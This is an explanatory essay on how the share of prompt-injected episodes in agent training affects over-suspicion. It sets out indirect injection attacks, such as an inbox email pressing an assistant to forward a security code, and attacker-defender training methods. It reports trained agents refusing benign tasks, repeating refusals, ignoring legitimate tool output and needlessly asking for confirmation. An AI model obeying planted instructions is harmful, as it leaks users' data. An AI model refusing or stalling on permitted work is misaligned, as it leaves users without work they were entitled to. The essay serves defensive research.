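# How the share of attacked training episodes affects false alarms in AI agents

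## Attacked and clean episodes in agent training

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools. Given a request, it might search the web, open a mailbox, edit a calendar or fill in a form, then use the result to choose its next step. A commercial example is the agent mode of the ChatGPT Atlas browser, which views web pages and clicks and types inside the user's browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

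Much of what an agent reads was written by strangers, and the model receives it in the same text as the user's request. The model has no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's output that an agent may read. This is called indirect prompt injection, whereas in direct prompt injection the hostile text comes through the user's own input. *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* credits Greshake and colleagues with pointing out the threat of indirect injection in 2023, and lists retrieved documents and calendar invites among the channels.

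Developers can train an agent to resist planted instructions, usually on a mix of tasks that contain an attack and tasks that do not. They have to choose the proportion, because an agent that sees too few attacks may learn little about them, but it may learn to distrust everything it retrieves if attacks are too common.

### One inbox, two emails

Suppose a user asks an assistant to change an account password and not to come back with questions. The account tool replies that it has emailed a verification code, so the assistant finds the code in the inbox and enters it, and the password changes. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on nearly this task with no attack present, and some of the agents trained to resist injections fail it.

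Now suppose an attacker has also sent a message to the inbox, claiming that the change cannot go through until the assistant forwards the latest security code to a certain address. The assistant should enter the code but not forward it. The benchmark of Debenedetti and colleagues includes a similar attack, in which the attacker's goal is to be sent the user's Facebook security code, and an email in the user's inbox is one place the injection can appear.

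Both emails reach the assistant through the same tool, concern the code, and may tell the assistant to do something. They differ in whether the instructed step serves the user's request. A blanket rule of ignoring instructions in tool outputs would stop the attack but also leave the password unchanged, so Dhouib and colleagues class it as a failure. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an agent cannot protect itself by ignoring a web page, because the page also holds the values and buttons that the task requires.

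### Episodes, shares and the two sides

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the user's request to the final answer or action. In the notation of Dhouib and colleagues, it starts in a state $s_0$ (the mailbox, the account and anything else the tools can access). At each turn the agent either calls a tool and receives an observation, or writes its final answer. A check $G_u$ on the final state $s_J$ returns 1 if the agent fulfilled the request and 0 if it did not.

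In an attacked episode, at least one observation contains an injection. In a clean episode none does. The attacker controls nothing else: the system prompt, the user's request and the model's weights stay out of reach. The attack share, or base rate, is the fraction of training episodes that contain an injection:

$$p = \frac{N_{\text{attacked}}}{N_{\text{attacked}} + N_{\text{clean}}}$$

The defender is the agent that developers are training to resist injections. The attacker is the source of the injections during training, which may be a list of templates or a second model.

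The effective attack share is the fraction of training episodes in which the agent meets a working injection. It can be lower than the planned share because an attacker may not inject in every episode that counts as attacked. Hashmi and colleagues evaluated their agents against three trained attackers that could wait or inject at each step, and these attackers requested an injection in only 66.5% to 81.0% of the episodes that counted as attacked. If an attacker behaved that way during training at a planned share of 50%, the agent would meet an injection in roughly 33% to 41% of its episodes, and a working injection in fewer still if some injections failed.

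### How developers train the defender

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. A developer collects inputs $x$ that contain injections, pairs each with a response $y_w$ that does the user's task, and adjusts the model to make that response more probable. The loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

which Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, give as the loss of StruQ, an earlier defense. Clean examples can enter through the same formula with an $x$ that has no injection in it, so the attack share is the proportion of attacked inputs in the dataset. The injections stay fixed throughout. Dhouib and colleagues use a relative of this method, self-distillation, in which the target is the whole next-token distribution of a frozen copy of the model that reads the clean version of the same episode.

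Fine-tuning of this kind raises the probability of the right response without any example of a wrong one. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why StruQ still lost more than half the time to attacks that optimize the wording of the injection. Their alternative is preference optimization, which trains on triples: an injected input $x$, a desirable response $y_w$ and an undesirable response $y_l$. In the inbox example, $y_w$ enters the code and $y_l$ forwards it. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the margin by which a model favors the desirable response, $m = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$. The loss compares two such margins:

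$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{trained}} - m_{\text{frozen}})\big)$$

Here $m_{\text{trained}}$ is computed from the model in training and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ from a frozen copy of it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant. The more strongly the model favors $y_w$ over $y_l$ compared with the frozen copy, the lower the loss. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues cut the success rate of the strongest attack they tested to 8% with no measured loss of utility. However, all their preference pairs use injected inputs, and Dhouib and colleagues note that this objective does not directly constrain how the model behaves when the context is clean.

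Reinforcement learning needs no written answers. The defender attempts the task, a program or a judge model scores the result, and the update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In group-relative training, of which GRPO is the common algorithm, the defender attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt $k$ with reward $R_k$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{s_R},$$

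its distance from the group's mean reward in units of the group's standard deviation. An attempt thus counts as good or bad only relative to the defender's other attempts at that task.

The injections for such training can come from a fixed stock or from an attacker that learns alongside the defender. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes building a stock by red-teaming the starting model offline, before adversarial training, and collecting the injection strings. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) argues that manually crafted attack patterns lack variety and leave agents open to new injections. It sets up training as a game between an attacker model and a defender model. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also trains the two together. The defender's reward combines safety and utility, and the attacker's reward on each task is the negative of the defender's mean reward.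 *GPT-Red* (2026) reuses existing training environments for agents and lets the attacker edit only a designated part of the input.

Hashmi and colleagues reward the attacker under stricter conditions. They save runs in which the defender succeeded without an attack, replay each one up to a chosen step, insert the injection there, and reward the attacker only if the defender then fails the task. Otherwise the attacker could earn rewards for tasks the defender would have failed anyway.

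The share of attacked episodes describes training less completely when the attacker learns. With a fixed stock of injections, a 50% share means much the same thing throughout training, but if the attacker improves, that 50% may consist mostly of weak injections early on and much stronger ones later.

### What a share counts

The attack share of a training set depends on whether it is counted by episode, tool output or decision. For example, a set might have 100 episodes, each with ten tool outputs and a decision by the agent after each output. If an attacker plants one injection in the third output of 50 episodes, 50% of the episodes are attacked, but only 5% of the tool outputs (50 of 1,000) carry an injection. The injection stays in the agent's context, so the agent makes eight of the ten decisions in each attacked episode with it in view, which is 40% of all decisions in the set.

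Published projects differ in the share of training data they attack and in the unit they use to count it. Dhouib and colleagues report an injection ratio of 0.5 per training example, where an example is a whole trajectory and several of its tool outputs may carry injections. Hashmi and colleagues call for a mixture of 50% new attacks, 25% attacks from earlier rounds and 25% clean tasks, so 75% of task inputs are attacked, with at most one injection per trajectory. Chen and colleagues use preference pairs, all of which are attacked.

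The figures 50, 75 and 100 count different units, so they can't be compared directly. A preference pair in *SecAlign* is a single exchange, with one instruction, one piece of data and two candidate responses. It has no sequence of tool calls that could go wrong partway through. Even within reinforcement learning, episodes can differ in how much they affect training. The loss that Hashmi and colleagues use averages over tokens, so longer episodes weigh more, and attacked episodes make up a larger share of the update than of the episode count if attacks lengthen them. The effect is probably small in that project, where agents averaged 7.41 actions in clean evaluation episodes and about 8 under the trained attackers. Converting between units would require knowing at least the length of the episodes and the number and position of the injections.

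### Four outcomes and three metrics

For each kind of episode there is one outcome the developer hopes for and one to avoid.

| Outcome | Episode | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack resisted | Attacked | The assistant does not forward the code |
| Attack obeyed | Attacked | The assistant forwards the code to the attacker |
| Clean task done | Clean | The assistant enters the code and the password changes |
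| Clean task wrongly abandoned | Clean | The assistant treats the verification email as an attack and stops |

The last row is a false alarm, a single case in which the agent treats clean content as an attack. Over-suspicion is the learned tendency to raise false alarms, whether the agent refuses the content, ignores it or hands the step back to the user. False alarms can also happen in attacked episodes. For example, an assistant that rejects both the attacker's message and the genuine verification email has resisted the attack but still failed the user.

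For that reason Debenedetti and colleagues attach two separate checks to every attacked episode, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal. Write $G_{\text{adv}}$ for the second check. The three standard metrics are then:

- Benign utility, the percentage of clean episodes with $G_u = 1$.
- Utility under attack, the percentage of attacked episodes with $G_u = 1$.
- Attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacked episodes with $G_{\text{adv}} = 1$.

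Definitions of utility under attack vary. Debenedetti and colleagues require the agent to complete the user's task without adversarial side effects, whereas Dhouib and colleagues require only that it complete the task. The difference matters when an agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, changing the password and forwarding the code. For an undefended Gemma model on AgentDojo, Dhouib and colleagues report a utility under attack of 64.0% and an ASR of 39.5%. These add up to 103.5%, so the agent must have completed both tasks in at least 3.5% of attacked episodes.

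A low ASR alone is weak evidence of a good defense, because an agent that does nothing obeys no attacks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default prompt, but the inspected transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request left details open. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. A filter can make ASR misleading in a similar way. On the same Gemma model, a classifier that deletes suspicious tool outputs lowered ASR from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also lowered utility under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%.

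*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) compared two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning lowered ASR from 0.91% to zero and utility under attack from 31.82% to 28.18%. The intervals around the two utility figures overlap for most of their length, so the drop in utility may be noise, although the paper describes the result as a small trade-off between security and usefulness.

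None of the three metrics counts false alarms directly. Benign utility comes closest, but agents also fail clean episodes because they miscalculate or pick the wrong tool. In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and suspicion is not a plausible explanation for the remaining failures. It is more useful to compare an agent's benign utility before and after defensive training. Even that change can include a general loss of skill, so distinguishing it from false alarms requires reading the transcripts or using tasks built for the purpose.

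Each of the three metrics is a rate within one kind of episode, either attacked or clean, so adding attacks to the test set does not systematically change it. The share of attacked episodes in training can affect the metrics only by changing what the agent learns. For a given defender, attacker and reward, the question is how many more attacks the agent resists as the developer raises that share, whether it still finishes the user's task while resisting them, and how many clean tasks it begins to abandon.

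## What over-suspicion looks like in trained agents

An agent can abandon a clean task at different points in the episode. Refusal at the start is the easiest of these failures to notice. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a model with defensive training that was given file tools and asked to find the quarterly report in the documents folder. It replied that it could not interact with file systems. The undefended version listed the folder and gave the answer in its second step.

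An agent may also start well and then stop before a step the user has authorized. In another transcript, the user asks the agent to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if the balance is above $1,000. The agent finds a balance of $1,247.50, then answers nine times in a row that it cannot proceed with financial transactions. It repeats itself because the software around the model treats a refusal or an unreadable action as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try again. If the model refuses every time, the episode runs to its step limit and the log records a timeout.

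Ignoring a tool's output is harder to spot than refusing a task. In the inbox example, an assistant that skips the genuine verification email may report only that the password change failed, so a developer who searches the transcripts for refusals will not find one. Dhouib and colleagues include training scenarios that the agent can finish only by acting on guidance in a tool's output.

Finally, the agent may hand the step back to the user. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when a task took an unplanned turn, such as a request for a one-time password sent by email. Asking is often sensible, for example before a large payment the user never mentioned, but it is a false alarm if the user has already approved the step or the agent could look up the answer itself.

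### The Autonomy Tax

Li and Zhao argue that defensive training causes failures like these on a large scale. They tested undefended, StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They say the StruQ training used 50,000 pairs with tags that separate instructions from tool outputs, and the SecAlign training used DPO on 30,000 preference triples. They also tested Meta SecAlign, a ready-made defended model that is built on Llama 3.1 8B and has a separate message role for untrusted data.

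The agents attempted the 97 user tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, with a limit of ten steps. The tasks contained no real attacks, but at each step the test software had a 30% chance of appending one of 50 attack-like phrases to the tool output.

| Model | Valid first action | Refusal at first step | Malformed first action | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
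| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Li and Zhao write that defended models failed at the first step on 47–77% of benign tasks, compared with 3% for undefended models. Apart from rounding, the table supports this for four of the five defended models. The fifth, Meta SecAlign, failed at the first step on 5.2% of tasks.

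The abstract's comparison of timeout rates, 99% for defended models and 13% for baselines, is less fair because the 99% comes from Mistral and the 13% from Llama. Undefended Mistral already timed out on 49.5% of tasks, so SecAlign training doubled its timeouts rather than increasing them sevenfold.

A second experiment used single prompts instead of agent tasks. The abstract describes 1,000 adversarial prompts, but the appendix lists 500 adversarial and 500 benign ones. Based on their first results with these prompts, Li and Zhao selected 350 difficult cases, made up of 289 attacks and 61 examples of harmless technical documentation. The StruQ and SecAlign models refused 25–71% of the harmless cases. Li and Zhao also report that 73–86% of attacks got past the defenses, though their breakdown shows 68% for StruQ on attacks that try to override instructions. The undefended Llama model let through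 14–22% of attacks, depending on the type.

### Distrust or lost skill

A first-step failure happens before the agent has read any tool output, so distrust of retrieved content cannot be the cause. Li and Zhao also observe this and call the problem incompetence. Yet they attribute all their results to the models learning to react to surface features of attacks, such as trigger words, instead of judging a text's purpose. That explanation is hard to apply to the first step of a benign task, where the agent has seen only its system prompt and an ordinary request.

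The two defenses also fail differently. The StruQ models mostly produce malformed actions, which suggests that they can no longer write tool calls in the required format. Training may have taught them a different output format from the one the test software expects. Li and Zhao checked for this by stripping StruQ's tags before reading each action and inspecting invalid outputs by hand. They found refusals, broken structure and violations of the action format. Stray tags are therefore an unlikely cause, but fine-tuning on another kind of answer could still have damaged the models' ability to follow the format.

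The SecAlign models write no malformed first actions and refuse almost half the tasks. Their training data may have taught them to refuse. In Li and Zhao's sample triple, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an injection. The preferred response declines to execute instructions from the file and warns that it looks adversarial, but it does not list the contents. In the original SecAlign, the preferred response does the user's task. If the sample is typical, Li and Zhao tested a version of SecAlign that rewards leaving the user's task undone, which the published method does not.

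First-step failures also do not reliably predict how the episode ends. StruQ-trained Llama produced a valid first action on only 22.7% of tasks but finished 80.4%, so it must have recovered from a failed first step on at least 57.7% of tasks. That does not fit the account in which retries meet the same failure every time. SecAlign-trained Mistral produced a valid first action on 53.6% of tasks but finished only 1.0%.

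The reported completion rates also probably include tasks that the agents didn't solve. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with the correct result, but completions and timeouts add up to 100% in every row, so no task is recorded as finished with a wrong answer. If undefended Llama-3-8B had solved 86.6% of AgentDojo, it would have beaten every model that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024. Episode lengths also suggest that some completions were failures. StruQ-trained Llama ended 41.2% of its tasks within two steps, although its first action was valid on only 22.7%. On at least 18.5% of tasks, its first action was invalid and it stopped by step two, which left no step for a successful tool call before the final answer. The real loss of utility could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

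SecAlign-trained Mistral is the most likely case of distrust in the agent experiment, because most of its problems began after it had read tool output. However, each step had a 30% chance of including an attack-like phrase, so an agent that had read three tool outputs had about a 66% chance ($1 - 0.7^3$) of having seen at least one. Li and Zhao report no run without these phrases, so it is unclear whether the model was reacting to them, to ordinary tool output, or to a task it could no longer carry out. Undefended Mistral saw the same kind of phrases and finished about half its tasks, so the phrases alone do not explain the defended model's collapse.

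The 350 prompts provide better evidence on one point and weaker evidence on the rest. Li and Zhao chose the cases for their failures. Defended models had carried out 160 of the attacks that undefended models refused, and the other 129 had got past several defenses. This selection almost guarantees high bypass rates and an advantage for the undefended model. They acknowledge that the set is meant to show "what kinds of failures occur" and not how often. Many of the example attacks are also requests typed directly to the model, such as a plea for realistic exploit dialogue for a novel. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow the user over the data, so obeying such a request is little evidence of how the model handles instructions planted in the data.

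Some refusals depend on content. SecAlign-trained Llama refused 1 of 30 harmless texts that used words like "override" in a general setting, but 14 of 31 that used them in a security setting. It would explain how to override a timeout but not how to bypass certificate checks in a development environment. A loss of skill would not produce that pattern, so this is real over-suspicion, at least in single-turn use. StruQ-trained Llama refused about 70% of both groups, but without a comparison group free of trigger words, it is impossible to say whether the words contributed to those refusals.

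On the full set of 500 benign prompts, before any selection, Meta SecAlign refused 0.2% when the prompt was in an ordinary user message and 3.6% when it was in the role for untrusted data. In a separate run on the agent tasks, with tool outputs in that role, it finished 89.7% of them and refused none.

These results do not measure how the share of attacked training episodes affects false alarms. Li and Zhao compare defended models with undefended ones, and each defense uses a single training set with a fixed mix of examples. The defenses also differ in loss, format and preferred response, so comparing them with each other cannot isolate the effect of the share either.

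### What a low attack success rate hides

Lack of skill can lower the attack success rate just as inaction can. In the experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues, models with low utility often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection had diverted them. *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents, found the same thing and called it "security by incompetence". Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not complete the attacker's goal.

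A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still fail most clean tasks. Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Meta SecAlign and found that the 8B model had a lower ASR than the 70B model, 5.3% compared with 9.0%, but solved only 5% of clean tasks, while the 70B model solved 55%.

Reporting benign utility next to attack success rate helps only if the clean tasks can expose over-suspicion, and many cannot. One AgentDojo task, for example, asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file, and the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, from the request alone. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan as it goes. A defense that made the agent fail all six and no others would lower benign utility by about 6 percentage points.

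They also point out that existing benchmarks rarely place a helpful instruction in third-party content. A defense can therefore score well on both security and utility while ignoring every instruction in that content. The tasks Li and Zhao used have the same gap, so their experiment could detect refusals and timeouts but was unlikely to detect an agent that ignores legitimate guidance.

### AgentDyn

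AgentDyn closes this gap by including at least one helpful instruction in the steps needed to complete each task. It has 60 user tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. For example, a shop may require a one-time password that arrives by email during the episode, or a GitHub conflict message may include an instruction to pull the latest changes before pushing. The tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Pairing each user task with the 9 or 10 attacks written for its suite gives 560 attacked cases.

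Li and colleagues also restrict where an attack can appear. AgentDojo puts an injection in the main text of a personal website, whose owner has no reason to attack her visitors. AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner that an outsider could plausibly buy, so the source of an instruction gives the agent some basis for deciding whether to follow it.

The table shows results for GPT-4o with several defenses, followed by Meta SecAlign and the model from which it was trained.

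| Agent and defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defense | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o, user's request repeated after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, ProtectAI detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o, Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
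| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, blocks every attack but completes no tasks. Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools at the start and often blocks one that becomes necessary later. The ProtectAI detector cannot distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so it removes content that the agent needs. These defenses are added around an unchanged GPT-4o, so their failures are not learned over-suspicion. However, they show how much sticking to the plan or discarding outside instructions reduces task completion when a task depends on such instructions.

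Meta SecAlign is the only trained defense in the comparison, and it keeps the best balance. Its benign utility is 45 points higher than its base model's, which is surprising because the training is meant to make a model ignore instructions. Li and colleagues do not explain the gain. A difference in how the two models were prompted, or in how the test software read their tool calls, could account for part of it, so the result is better read as a sign that defensive training did no visible damage than as evidence that it helped.

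*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. It trained Qwen3.6-27B on 19,157 preference pairs, all with an injection in the input. As in the Meta SecAlign recipe, the preferred response was the undefended model's answer to the clean version of the same input. The model solved 71.7% of clean AgentDyn tasks both before and after training with the paper's new loss, while the attack success rate fell from 22.0% to zero. After training with the Meta SecAlign recipe instead, it solved 76.7% of the clean tasks, or three more out of 60. Training only on attacked examples therefore need not make an agent abandon clean tasks, at least when the examples are single exchanges that reward a normal answer.

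AgentDyn is small, so differences of a few tasks mean little. For an agent that solves 55% of 60 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points in each direction. The agents also kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues made the tasks runnable by adding a system instruction to complete them all without asking. This removed most of the evidence about one form of over-suspicion, which is how readily each agent asks the user to confirm a step.

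Some of the helpful instructions might also make a careful person hesitate. In one, a friend recommends a discount site that asks for the user's shopping account email. In another, a friend sends her own username and password and asks the user to buy her a light bulb. An agent that balks at these will lose points, though whether it has made a mistake is debatable.

### Telling suspicion from lost competence

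Some failures on AgentDyn, as on AgentDojo, happen because the tasks are hard. Undefended GPT-4o completed every attacked task that required two steps but only 23.6% of those that required more than ten. Before attributing a failure to suspicion, a developer needs to know whether the agent could have completed the task if it had trusted the instruction.

One way to find out is to run each task twice. In the first version the helpful instruction arrives through a tool, as in AgentDyn. In the second version the user gives the same instruction in the request, for example by telling the assistant to expect a code by email and to enter it. Let $t$ be the success rate when the instruction comes through the tool and $u$ the rate when it comes from the user, with subscript 0 before defensive training and 1 after it. The total loss on the tool version then splits into two parts:

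$$t_0 - t_1 = \underbrace{(u_0 - u_1)}_{\text{lost skill}} + \underbrace{\big[(u_1 - t_1) - (u_0 - t_0)\big]}_{\text{added suspicion}}$$

Suppose that training lowers $u$ from 80% to 70% and $t$ from 75% to 40%. The agent loses 35 points on the tool version. It also loses 10 points when the user gives the instruction, so 10 of the 35 reflect lost skill, and the other 25 are lost only when the instruction comes from a tool. This split is approximate, since an instruction in the request may also make the task easier to plan. Neither Li and Zhao nor Li and colleagues report such a comparison.

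*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a related test that works on single actions. It is a defense that re-runs the agent with the instructions in outside content weakened, to see whether a proposed tool call depends on them. The same replay could also detect an agent that silently ignores a tool's output. If removing a helpful instruction never changes what the agent does next, the agent was not using it.

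Sorting failures by type takes less work. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) sorts 149 failed attacks on one web agent and finds that 75% failed because the agent refused, 15% because of invalid actions, 8% because the interface was blocked and 2% because of timeouts. Refusing was the right response to those attacks, but the same categories would also be useful for failed tasks that contain no attack, as long as the developer traces each timeout to the refusal or error that started it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) covers steps handed back to the user by reporting how much human approval an agent needs alongside its task completion rate.

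These measurements can identify suspicion in a trained agent, but not which part of the training caused it. To test whether the attacks did, a developer would also have to train a control model on the same tasks, in the same format and for the same number of updates, but without the injections. If the control also refuses or garbles its first step, the attacks did not cause that behavior. To measure the effect of the attack share, the developer would need several models that differ only in the share of training episodes containing an injection.

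## How the share of attacks shifts the point at which an agent distrusts content

If a developer trained several agents that differed only in their share of attacked episodes, the developer could use statistical decision theory to predict how their false alarms would differ. In this simple theory, the agent can only trust a piece of content or reject it, and it cannot always tell which is right.

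### A rule for trusting or rejecting

In the inbox example, an email contains an instruction for the assistant to do something with a code. The assistant has some evidence $e$ about the email, such as its sender, its wording and whether the user's request gave any reason to expect it. Rejecting the genuine verification email is a false alarm, with loss $c_F$, and trusting the attacker's message is a miss, with loss $c_M$. We assume for simplicity that correct decisions have zero loss.

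Trusting the email then has an expected cost of $P(\text{attack} \mid e)\,c_M$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $P(\text{clean} \mid e)\,c_F$. The agent should reject the email when trusting costs more:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid e)\,c_M > P(\text{clean} \mid e)\,c_F$$

The attack share enters through Bayes' theorem. Write $\pi$ for the share, to keep $p$ free for probabilities. The odds that the email is an attack are

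$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid e)}{P(\text{clean} \mid e)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{attack})}{P(e \mid \text{clean})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio $L(e)$, which measures how much more often this evidence turns up in attacks than in clean content. Putting the two formulas together gives the rule. The agent should reject when

$$L(e) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{c_F}{c_M}.$$

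With equal costs and a 50% share, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent rejects anything that looks more like an attack than like clean content. At a 90% share it is 1/9, so the agent rejects even an email whose features are five times as common in clean mail as in attacks. At a 1% share, the agent rejects an email only if its features are more than 99 times as common in attacks as in clean mail.

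Training that rewards good outcomes should push the agent toward this rule without the agent having to calculate anything, at least for content it finds ambiguous. If the agent cannot tell two emails apart, it has to treat them alike, and the treatment that earns the most reward in training depends on what share of such emails were attacks.

To put numbers on the effect, suppose that all the evidence reduces to one suspicion score $x$. Clean content has scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacks follow the same distribution moved up by $d'$, the separation. With equal costs, the agent should reject when

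$$x > \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For a separation of 2, the cutoff and the two kinds of error are as follows.

| Attack share in training | Cutoff on $x$ | Clean content rejected | Attacks trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 2% | 54% |
| 25% | 1.55 | 6% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 75% | 0.45 | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | −0.10 | 54% | 2% |

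This is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. I assumed normal curves and a separation of 2 to keep the arithmetic easy, but the direction of the effect does not depend on those assumptions. In this example, each increase in the share of attacks adds more false alarms for every miss it prevents. Going from a 50% to a 75% share prevents about 10 misses per 100 attacks and adds about 17 false alarms per 100 clean items. Going from 75% to 90% prevents only 4 more misses and adds 21 more false alarms.

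The result also depends on whether $\pi$ is the share of episodes that contain an attack or the share of tool outputs that carry an injection. In the training set described earlier, half of the 100 episodes contain an attack, but only 50 of the 1,000 tool outputs carry an injection. If the agent judges whole episodes, $\pi$ is 0.5 and both error rates are 16%. If it judges each output separately, $\pi$ is 0.05, and the same model predicts that it will raise false alarms on 0.7% of clean outputs and miss 68% of attacks. A developer who reports a 50% share could therefore be training either a cautious agent or a very trusting one.

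The penalties for false alarms and misses move the cutoff just as the attack share does, because the rule multiplies the two ratios. A 90% share with false alarms penalized nine times as heavily as misses gives the same cutoff as a 50% share with equal penalties. It is therefore hard to tell from the attack share alone how suspicious the agent should become.

### Where the rule does not apply

The share of attacks matters much less if attacks are easy to recognize. With a separation of 6 instead of 2, raising the share from 50% to 90% increases false alarms from 0.13% to 0.42%. The rate roughly triples, but few users would notice. Moving the cutoff affects only ambiguous content, and hardly any content is ambiguous at that separation.

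An agent that sees more attacks in training might learn to recognize them better, which would increase the separation $d'$. The table leaves out this effect because it holds $d'$ at 2. If raising the share from 50% to 75% also raised $d'$ from 2 to 3, false alarms would fall from 16% to 13%, and misses from 16% to 3%. An experiment could therefore find that a higher attack share reduces false alarms without contradicting the rule, because the rule predicts more suspicion only when the agent's ability to tell attacks from clean content stays fixed.

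The rule also fails if one action is best whether or not the content is an attack. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes this as dominance. If one choice never costs more than another, whatever the truth turns out to be, an optimal decision-maker has no reason ever to pick the other. An assistant can often finish the user's task and leave the planted text alone. If a message asks it to forward a code and the user's task does not require that, ignoring the message is right even if the sender was an honest colleague who wrote to the wrong person. The assistant does not have to decide whether it is looking at an attack, so the attack share should not affect what it does. (The reward used in training has to score the outcomes this way too.)

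The verification email is different because the assistant cannot change the password without it, so ignoring the email is right only if it is an attack. Over-suspicion caused by the share of attacks in training should therefore appear mainly in tasks that depend on an outside instruction or value, as those in AgentDyn do, and much less in tasks the agent can plan from the request alone.

Finally, the rule describes where training would end up if it ran long enough on a flexible enough model. A language model starts defensive training with tendencies from its earlier training, and a short run may move it only part of the way, by an amount the formula does not predict.

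### When real attacks are rarer than training attacks

When real attacks are rare, an agent trained on a matching share of attacks would see hardly any of them, so training sets tend to contain a far larger share of attacks than the agent would meet in use. Medical researchers often create the same kind of mismatch when they train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then apply it to a population in which few people are sick. Statisticians have a standard correction for this.

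Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction for any number of classes. For two classes it is easiest to write in odds. If $\pi$ is the share in training and $\pi'$ is the share in use,

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{odds from the classifier} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a classifier trained on emails of which half were attacks gives a new email a 90% probability of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one email in 1,000 is really an attack, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The classifier would have to give a probability above 99.9% for the email to be more likely an attack than not.

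Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, then applied it to test sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the cases. At 10%, the unadjusted network classified 90.1% of cases correctly. Correcting its outputs with the true share raised this to 94.0%.

The true share is often unknown in practice, so they also estimated it from the unlabeled test cases. Their method starts with the training share, corrects the outputs, takes the average corrected probability as a new estimate of the share, and repeats until the estimate settles. The final estimate was 14.7% instead of the true 10%, but accuracy still rose to 93.6%.

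The correction works only if attacks and clean content each look the same in use as they did in training, and only their proportions change. Attackers have a strong incentive to break this condition by writing messages unlike those in the training set. Clean content can also differ, for example if a developer trains on short synthetic emails and the agent then reads long forwarded threads. In either case, changing the prior does not correct the probabilities.

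Elkan approaches the same mismatch through costs. If correct decisions are free, the agent should reject content when the probability of an attack is above

$$p^* = \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

A developer can change the training mix so that a learner that always decides at 0.5 acts as if it used this threshold. Elkan proves that the developer should multiply the number of negative examples, here the clean ones, by $p^*/(1-p^*)$, which equals $c_F/c_M$. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should keep one clean example in nine.

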